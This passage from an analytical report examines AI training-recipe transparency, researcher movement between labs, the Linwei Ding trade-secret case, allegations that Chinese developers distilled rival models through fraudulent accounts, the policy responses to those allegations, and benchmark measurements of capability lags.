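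The total score counts many things that would not help anyone train a model, such as a whistleblower policy. Thirty of the indicators are closer to a training recipe, covering how the company acquired its data, what the data contains, the computing it used, and the model's basic design.

| Developer | Country | Total score (of 100) | Recipe-related indicators met (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | 95 | 30 |
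| Writer | United States | 72 | 21 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 66 | 16 |
| Anthropic | United States | 46 | 4 |
| Google | United States | 41 | 5 |
| Amazon | United States | 39 | 3 |
| OpenAI | United States | 35 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | 10 |
| Meta | United States | 31 | 10 |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | 7 |
| Mistral | France | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney | United States | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | United States | 14 | 1 |

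In their text, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's total as both 43 and 46, and Meta's as 28. The table uses the totals that fit their published average of 40.69.

American companies average 43 points, and the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, average 29. But both Chinese companies did better than Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI on the recipe-related indicators. The American lead comes mainly from disclosures about use, monitoring and accountability. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories may suit Western companies better, although a Chinese-speaking team member did an extra search on the two Chinese companies.

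Even the narrower count misses much of what followers need. It excludes descriptions of reinforcement learning algorithms and their settings, the details that made DeepSeek's R1 report so useful. The fuller version of that report also came out in September 2025, after the first round of scoring. The index covers one flagship model per company, chosen in May 2025. Mistral's was Medium 3, about which the company disclosed almost nothing, but a month later it described in detail how it had trained Magistral from that model.

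The index is more informative about whether outsiders can check results. Only IBM released code that lets others train its model, and only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Outsiders therefore have to infer any overlap from a model's behaviour, as the Fudan team did when it gave Qwen the first part of each test problem.

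IBM also published a cost breakdown, which is rare. It estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training. A developer trying to reproduce the model who budgeted only for the final pretraining run would have a fifth of the money needed.

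### Whether leading developers publish less

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. Much of this movement reflects changes in method. In 2024 the team began asking companies to write their own reports, and companies used them to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. Fewer companies also took part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

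Some companies clearly withheld information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its score rose over the longer period. About half the companies described the stages and objectives of training, fewer than in earlier editions.

In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading language-model developers (then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) would publish less on average in each following year than they did at the time, and 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best models. The developers in Cottier's GPT-3 study had almost always published their algorithmic details and numerical settings. In the 2025 index, Google and OpenAI met none of the four indicators on basic model information, which include size and architecture. This is better evidence for the forecast than the fall in the average score, because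 it does not depend on how the index changed.

Cottier also gave a 70% chance that, in reaction, some developer would spend at least five years within a year of the frontier, deliberately spreading its capabilities. His example was Meta, but DeepSeek, founded the year after the forecast, has since fitted the description better.

### Delayed papers and changing release policies

OpenAI and DeepMind were already holding back papers for months in 2020, and by 2025 DeepMind had made this a formal policy. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarizes Financial Times reporting, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. According to Fortune (2026), the embargo covers some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. The Financial Times report drew on seven current and former DeepMind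 scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), so the policy's existence seems well supported. The number of papers it has delayed is unknown.

A six-month embargo is longer than DeepSeek took to match o1's AIME score. A strong rival may therefore catch up from a demonstration before the paper appears, while a university group that depends on the paper has to wait. Embargoes also make the history of techniques harder to reconstruct. If DeepMind uses a method in January and publishes it in July, a rival that finds the same method in May will look like its inventor.

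Chinese developers moved both toward and away from releasing weights during the same period, so the labels "open" and "closed" fit individual models better than companies, let alone China as a whole. Moonshot kept the weights of Kimi k1.5 private in January 2025, then released Moonlight a month later and the much larger Kimi K2 in July. Baidu, which had long sold its Ernie models as a closed service, released weights for the Ernie 4.5 family that June. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3 in April 2025 but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through an API in September. In early 2026, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.5, and Z.ai, MiniMax and Ant Group also released weights for new models.

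### Open weights and open recipes

Wan and colleagues found that open-weight developers were more transparent on average, but largely because of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged about 30 points. The company Writer, which kept its weights closed, scored 72.

The index covers only companies, so it omits the most fully documented models, such as the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and Switzerland's Apertus 1.5. Comparing them with R1, one of the better-described open-weight models, shows what their fuller releases add.

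| What an outsider might want to do | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 or Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model and test its scores again | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it or train another model on its answers | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data for test questions | No | Yes |
| Repeat the original training | No, only rebuild it with new data and code | Yes, with enough computing power |
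| Remove one ingredient and retrain | Only in a rebuild | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Study how an ability developed during pretraining | No, only the finished base model is public | Yes, from saved checkpoints |
| Learn why the developer rejected other options | Only where the report explains | Only where the documents explain |

Even a complete release is unlikely to yield exactly the same weights on different hardware, and it does not give a new team the experience needed to notice and fix a failing run. Few groups can afford to repeat pretraining, so most will use the released material for smaller experiments.

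Those experiments can still settle questions that open weights leave unresolved, which makes open recipes more useful for finding out what caused a capability. Mao and colleagues needed saved versions of OLMo-2, an earlier Allen Institute model, to find out when during training random rewards began to work. Outside researchers cannot run that test on Qwen2.5, because Alibaba has not released its intermediate versions. Open weights still spread capabilities quickly, and Qwen has been the more common starting point for new models.

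### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

Researchers have experience that documents leave out. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from the Hoover Institution and Stanford, is the most detailed public study of one frontier laboratory's staff. It uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to find the affiliations of the people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. An update (Hoover Institution, 2026) added the papers on DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4.

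| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Affiliated with a US institution at any time | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The study makes a good case that China can train people for frontier work without sending them abroad. The exact share of all authors who have been only at Chinese institutions is less certain. It could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, because the update has no affiliations for 85 authors. Nearly a quarter of the V3 paper's authors worked in data annotation or in business and compliance, so not everyone in the sample is a researcher.

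Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have purely Chinese records, a much smaller share than in the whole group. These long-serving authors probably know the most about how DeepSeek trains its models. The 2025 study also counted 31 people who appeared on all of the first five papers. They must be the same people, so DeepSeek was still crediting its entire original core in April 2026. That continuity may have mattered more than where anyone studied. The four core contributors to one of DeepSeek's 2024 papers were also core contributors to R1.

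Zegart and Johnston describe US experience among DeepSeek's authors as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China, which is a stronger claim than their data supports. Of the 49 authors with US ties in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the US. Only 17 of the 499 institutions in all the authors' records were private companies, and most of the rest were universities and research institutes. People can become better researchers at an American university, but they rarely learn there how OpenAI or Google trains its largest models. However, the records come from OpenAlex, which builds them mainly from published papers, so they can miss jobs at companies that publish little.

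Some of the matches also look wrong. The authors' current US affiliations include Boston Children's Hospital and a drug company. Zegart and Johnston list Wenfeng Liang among the people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. DeepSeek's founder has that name, but his public biographies describe a career in China, so the catalogue may have combined two people's records. Such errors could greatly affect the finding that authors with US ties are the most accomplished, because in the 2025 study, nine people with at least five years in the United States accounted for nearly two-fifths of that group's citations.

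The comparison with OpenAI is also weaker than it seems. Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's team was more experienced than its reputation suggested. The median core member had 501 citations, against 338 for the authors credited on o1, but this compares DeepSeek's core with OpenAI's whole team. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249.

### Staying in the United States or leaving

In the 2026 update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them had returned. The Hoover Institution treats this as evidence that the United States has trouble keeping the researchers it trains.

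These figures cannot measure how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, because the sample consists of people who worked with a Chinese company. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, 900 stay and 100 go home. A survey of employers in China would find that nearly all their American-trained staff had returned to China, although 90% of the 1,000 had stayed in the United States. To measure retention, a study would have to start with everyone who trained in the United States and follow them for years.

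The update shows that a Chinese laboratory can recruit people with long careers in the United States, but not that they left because of American policy or that DeepSeek needed them to train its models.

### Moves between laboratories

Moves between frontier companies are more likely to carry knowledge of a training recipe. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, Fortune reports, citing Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent. These figures do not show how many people changed countries, because DeepMind is based in London but also has staff in the United States, where all three employers are based.

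DeepMind has tried to slow such moves. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that bar some departing employees from joining rival companies for months, and some senior researchers for a full year on pay. In a year, much of what a person knows about settings and software can go out of date, but good judgement about which experiments to try probably loses less of its value.

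Zeki's researchers suggest that DeepMind's publication rules may have made it less attractive to people who want to publish. Cottier had also argued that openness helps laboratories recruit. But Anthropic, the leading destination, discloses less about its data and computing than Google does, so freedom to publish is unlikely to be the main reason people moved there.

Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 is unusually well documented because Irving described to Cottier what happened afterwards. More often, the record shows only that a researcher changed employers. Keller Jordan, the main developer of Muon, joined OpenAI around the end of 2024, but nothing public establishes whether OpenAI trained its models with Muon before or after he joined.

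Employment records also leave out conversations at conferences, informal advice and unlisted consulting work. To show that a hire brought a technique to a new employer, an analyst with complete job records would still need evidence that the employer adopted it after the hire arrived and could not easily have learned it from a paper.

### What a Google engineer took

Court records can be much more specific about what someone took. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. Ding told potential investors that the new company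 could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The files described the design of Google's own AI chips and its GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them to train a model, and a custom network card. Papers usually describe this supporting part of a training recipe only in outline. The Justice Department's list of trade secret categories did not include model weights, training data or the settings for a particular model.

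A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew the conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

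Ding received a 12-month sentence. By October, Ding was appealing the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department was appealing over the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The United States had by then sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four other Chinese firms. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

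None of these accounts identifies a working supercomputer or a trained model that came from the files. Detailed chip designs would be hard to use without a manufacturer able to make the chips, but the coordinating software might help a company that already had a large cluster. The case proves that an employee took valuable infrastructure secrets while planning to use them in China. It doesn't show how much the secrets advanced Chinese AI, and it reveals little about undetected thefts.

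### The case for secrecy and its costs

Secrecy can slow competitors, as DeepSeek's omissions slowed ByteDance. Cottier estimated that a lack of ready-made training data delayed EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by about four weeks, and that missing training code delayed EleutherAI far longer than it delayed Meta. Withholding training details therefore tends to slow weak groups more than the rich rivals a company worries about most.

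The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold weights than to withhold recipes. A criminal group is much more likely to download a capable model than to spend millions of dollars training one, and a developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason Google had not released its LaMDA model. A detailed recipe could still be useful to a well-funded government or company, especially if it explained how to produce a dangerous ability cheaply.

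The main harm from withholding details is that errors last longer. Liu and colleagues found the length bias in GRPO because DeepSeek had published the formula. Had DeepSeek kept it private, its own staff might have gone on treating longer answers as a sign of better reasoning. Without the test code or information about overlap between the test and the training data, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a reported gain in scores is real, and they may spend months trying to reproduce one that isn't.

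Safety information can also be late or incomplete. Fortune (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview and three weeks later published a model card of only six pages. British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a public commitment and said the card had no substantive detail about outside evaluations. Google DeepMind defended its practices. Only four of the 13 companies in the transparency index evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time, and none gave outsiders what they needed to reproduce tests of its safeguards.

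A company can keep its recipe secret and still publish information about risks and safeguards. Anthropic met only four of the 30 recipe-related indicators, but three of the five on risks and four of the five on safeguards built into the model. DeepSeek disclosed more of its recipe but met only one indicator in each of those safety groups. Commercial secrecy is therefore a poor excuse for withholding risk evaluations. It does hinder research on how training produces unsafe behaviour, because outsiders can do that research only on models whose developers have released the data and training stages.

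## Evidence on training from another laboratory's outputs

A company can keep its training recipe secret, but to sell a model it must show customers the model's answers, and a rival can train on them. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. Experiments with open models show fairly clearly what distillation can do. It is much harder to establish how far particular laboratories have trained on their rivals' models, because laboratories rarely release their training data.

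### What the student learns

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the older form of distillation, the developer trains the student to match all these probabilities. The error at each position is

Σ p(v) log [p(v) ÷ q(v)]

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and it is simplest when both models use the same tokens.

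A customer of a commercial model usually gets only text. The student then learns to predict each token the teacher wrote, and the error is

−log q(w)

where w is that token. Suppose a teacher would continue a solution with "so" 60% of the time, "but" 30% and "wait" 10%. Matching the probabilities teaches the student about all three words at once. A single written answer contains only one of them, most likely "so", and gives no hint that the teacher sometimes stops to check its work. Over many answers the student sees the three words in roughly the right proportions, so training on text can achieve much the same result with more data. Epoch AI calls "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text, but most people now use the word for both methods.

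A reasoning model's text shows the intermediate steps, checks and changes of approach that make up much of its skill, but not the reward rules, training settings or failed experiments behind it. For example, nobody could have learned from R1's answers that DeepSeek had set GRPO's update limit to 10. A developer who trains a student model on such text can therefore give it the teacher's ability while learning almost nothing about how to produce that ability from scratch.

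A developer can also use a rival's model to grade the answers of the model it is training, in place of a reward model, or to write new problems for reinforcement learning. The developer still has to run the reinforcement learning, so this saves less work than training directly on the rival model's answers.

### Smaller students learn less

DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models of four sizes on the same 800,000 samples. The table includes GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In the majority-vote column, a problem counts as solved if the most common of 64 answers was right.

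| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7% | 80.0% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 83.3% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 52.7% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

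Since the training samples were the same, the decline must come from differences between the student models. Size probably explains most of it, but the two smaller models also started from mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, while the two larger ones started from general versions.

The gap between the smallest and largest students was much wider on GPQA than on MATH-500. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The largest student scored 37 points above that and the smallest only 9. On MATH-500, the smallest student scored only about 10 points below the largest. A developer who tested only on MATH-500 might conclude that a model with a twentieth of the parameters had kept nearly all of the teacher's ability.

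On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter student's most common answers were right as often as the 32-billion-parameter student's, but its single answers were much less reliable. This suggests that it mainly lost consistency. Majority voting did not close the gap for the smallest student, which seems to have lost the ability to solve many of the problems.

The student's training before distillation also matters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0% on the AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, although the Llama student did better on GPQA.

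Independent tests support DeepSeek's score for the 14-billion-parameter student. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports about two dozen runs on the 2024 AIME that averaged about 70% and ranged from 56.7% to 80%. The same model averaged about 51% on the 2025 problems, a drop of about 19 points. R1 dropped about 5 points, to 75%, when DeepSeek tested it on half of the 2025 problems. This comparison is weak evidence because the two models' 2025 tests used different sets of problems, but it fits the common worry that distilled models do worse outside familiar benchmarks.

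### How much computing distillation saves

Training the student model takes little compute. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. By the approximation used earlier for GPT-3 (6 × parameters × tokens), one pass of that data through a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly one four-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. This excludes the compute DeepSeek had already used to train the teacher and Alibaba had used to pretrain the student.

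A fairer measure is how much more computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without a teacher model. Epoch AI estimates that matching the distilled Qwen models' GPQA scores without distillation would take several times as much pretraining compute, and matching their MATH scores would take hundreds of times as much or more. For broad ability, it thinks the evidence weakly suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold.

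The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. That bound applies only to Olmo 3, and another student model with a stronger teacher could save more. Epoch AI also points to OpenAI's "mini" models, which it thinks may have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller models did considerably worse on some benchmarks.

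These comparisons measure different savings, in tokens for Olmo 3 and in parameters for the mini models, and neither converts neatly into a saving in total computing. Epoch AI also warns that student models lose ability as they get smaller, that developers may tune them to particular benchmarks, and that a leading company can keep its best model from the public. A severalfold saving would help a poorer laboratory a great deal, but Epoch AI doubts that it would make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power.

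### Anthropic's account records

The most detailed public allegations come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the use broke its terms of service.

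| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, and uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents and coordinating the use of tools |

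DeepSeek gets most of the attention in this debate, but Anthropic attributes only about 1% of the exchanges to it. Even that number could matter, because the Shanghai Jiao Tong group roughly matched o1-preview on the AIME with fewer, using tens of thousands of solutions from OpenAI's API. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. That is 25 times the amount needed to distil R1, but less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Data on this scale could substantially improve post-training but not replace pretraining.

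Account records can show who sent a request, what they asked for and what they received. Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is accurate, that is good evidence of a planned effort to collect Claude's answers.

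The records can't show whether a company trained on the answers, discarded them, or used them to compare Claude with its own model. Even proof that it trained on them would not show how much they helped. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could do with their own models. Fox News reports that Jacob Klein of Anthropic called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", although Anthropic could not precisely quantify them.

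Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the logs, so outsiders cannot check its attribution. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome and used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips. These are reasons for caution, though Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

Anthropic later made a similar allegation against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over six weeks. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the head of a cybersecurity company, who took that volume as clear evidence of attempted replication. But it averages about 27 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Coordinated, similar requests from many accounts are stronger evidence in such cases, and Anthropic also treats them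 as the main sign of distillation.

### Allegations from OpenAI and the US government

In January 2025, the press reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs to train R1. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' China committee in February 2026 about signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil leading American models, including OpenAI's own. The letter concerns attempts continuing a year after R1's release, so it does not settle how DeepSeek trained R1.

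In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. Johnson reports that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Fable had only recently come out, and pretraining a model of K3's size (2.8 trillion parameters) probably takes months, so any data from Fable most likely entered late in training.

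The US government made its broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

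The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the activity that distillation is central. That inference is weak because a company can collect billions of tokens from a rival and still make most of its progress through its own pretraining and reinforcement learning. The advisory also reports that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development, so at least some of its use of Claude was ordinary work.

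The agencies list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but all three came out at least five months after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly came out early enough to have contributed to the original R1, and neither was a reasoning model.

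The accused companies have given few public replies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it reported Anthropic's allegations, and Moonshot had not answered CyberScoop when Johnson's article on K3 appeared there. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

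### Did R1 need OpenAI's answers?

When *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, *Scientific American* reports. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model's training data probably included AI-written text from the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called its rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

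DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples copied from OpenAI. It leaves open whether DeepSeek used another company's model or trained on other kinds of answers. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the company did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining. But R1's post-training also reused non-reasoning examples from V3, and the denial does not show where those came from.

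The referee Lewis Tunstall could not be certain that R1's training data contained no OpenAI examples, but argued that other laboratories' replications meant copying was not needed to explain R1. Results from ByteDance, StepFun and Mistral support this argument for reasoning. They show that DeepSeek could have trained R1 as it described, though they can't prove that it did.

Researchers at the University of Virginia thought DeepSeek had probably used distillation. They argued in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* that a good conversational model otherwise needs expensive human judgements of answers to realistic requests, whereas a rival's model can supply good answers cheaply. They proposed distilling different models into newly pretrained ones to see which abilities the new models acquire. This test could show whether distillation plausibly explains a model's abilities, but not whether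 DeepSeek had used it.

The two views are compatible because they concern different abilities. The rebuilds tested mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the answer, but not whether a company could cheaply match R1's writing or general helpfulness without a rival's outputs. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning is enough to explain R1's mathematical reasoning, but the origin of its conversational skill is uncertain.

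### The legal and policy response

American companies can close accounts that break their terms of use, but they have few good legal remedies against a developer in China. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy group, thinks US computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably inadequate against large-scale, organised distillation. Trade-secret law fits poorly because companies willingly show their models' answers to customers. Critics also point out that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without permission, and several face lawsuits over it.

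The main bill in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require the government to assess attempts to extract the abilities of closed American models and to publish a list of those responsible, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The government could then impose sanctions on those listed or add them to the Entity List, which restricts what US companies may export to them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that it would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*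 (2026).

A day after the committee's vote, the White House issued a memo accusing foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Newsday reports that the administration promised to work with American AI companies to identify it. According to Asia Times, Kratsios, who signed the memo, wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The results for the models distilled from R1 support his statement, which fits poorly with the security agencies' later claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.

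In October a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a more limited bill. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A definition is needed because distillation is also a routine technique. Companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and DeepSeek's licence lets anyone train on R1's answers.

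The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee took a stronger position in a joint report on 20 November. They found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and recommended penalizing those responsible. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge all the evidence behind it. The public rebuilds of R1 suggest that the finding is too broad if it includes the basic method for training reasoning models.

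The US government had taken less action than these statements might suggest. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

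The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, which would make the answers less useful for training. If a company wrongly suspected a researcher, the researcher could also get worse answers without knowing it, and then publish a score for the model that was too low.

### Why students still need reinforcement learning

A student model trained only on a teacher model's answers learns mostly from situations the teacher reached, so it may have few examples of how to recover from mistakes the teacher would not have made. The problem grows with the length of the task. If the student has a 1% chance at each step of entering an unfamiliar situation, it has a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten steps, but only a 37% chance for 100 steps. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can often recover. Reinforcement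 learning addresses the problem directly, because the student learns from the results of its own attempts.

Epoch AI cites a related point from Nathan Lambert, who writes *Interconnects*: to reason well across many kinds of tasks, a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts. A company that relies on distillation therefore still needs tasks, reliable ways to check answers, and software that can run thousands of attempts at once. A rival's model can help write the tasks and grade the attempts, but it can't supply the chips or a team that knows how to keep the training stable.

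DeepSeek came to a similar view from its own experiments. It found distillation economical and effective for small models, but thought that going beyond existing abilities would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It left reinforcement learning out of its distilled models to show what distillation could do alone, and expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve them substantially.

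### How distillation confuses reproduction

A laboratory that trains on another's outputs can match its published score without testing its method. Suppose one laboratory reports that a new form of reinforcement learning raised a base model from 20% to 70% on the AIME. A second laboratory fine-tunes the same base model on answers from the first laboratory's model, reaches 67%, and then runs the new method and reaches 70%. The final scores agree, but the method added only three points for the second laboratory, which is less than one problem and could easily be due to chance. Even a faulty version of the method might have produced the same result.

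Developers can avoid much of this confusion by reporting scores from both before and after reinforcement learning, as K2-Think's developers did. Without the earlier score, readers could have credited reinforcement learning with an improvement that came mostly from fine-tuning on worked solutions.

Accidental distillation is harder to rule out. Web pages now contain many answers from reasoning models, so a new base model may have learned from them before its developer runs any reinforcement learning. A base model released before o1, such as Qwen2-Math-7B, avoids this problem but is a weak starting point for new work. A newer base model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, at least lets researchers search for text that came from other models.

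When several groups distil the same teacher, their results can agree because of the shared data and seem to confirm one another's methods. ByteDance's rebuild of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning is better evidence that the method works than the best 32-billion-parameter models distilled from R1, although those models scored far higher on the AIME.

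## Benchmark measurements of the lag

Benchmark scores show how long a laboratory took to catch up with a rival, but not how it did so. Most 2026 estimates place Chinese or open-weight models two to ten months behind the leading closed models. Much of that range comes from how researchers define the lag and which tests they use.

### Calculating a lag

A capability lag is the time between the first model from one group reaching a given score and the first model from another group reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to reach certain scores on several benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to reach them, on 20 January 2025, so the lag is 130 days, or 4.3 months.

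Other tests produce very different results for the same milestone. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined several reasoning tests into one score for the research firm SemiAnalysis, while *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used a separate set of tasks.

| Test | First open-weight model to match o1-preview | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, using developers' own scores | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | About 2.5 months |
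| Fixed score levels on several benchmarks | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| SemiAnalysis's combined score | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Tasks in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | None yet | More than 11 months |

Followers unsurprisingly caught up first on the AIME, which suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SemiAnalysis also used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A lag measured on one test is therefore weak evidence of the lag on others.

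### Looking backward and looking forward

A backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. People planning for the spread of a dangerous ability usually want the forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure it until the follower reaches that level.

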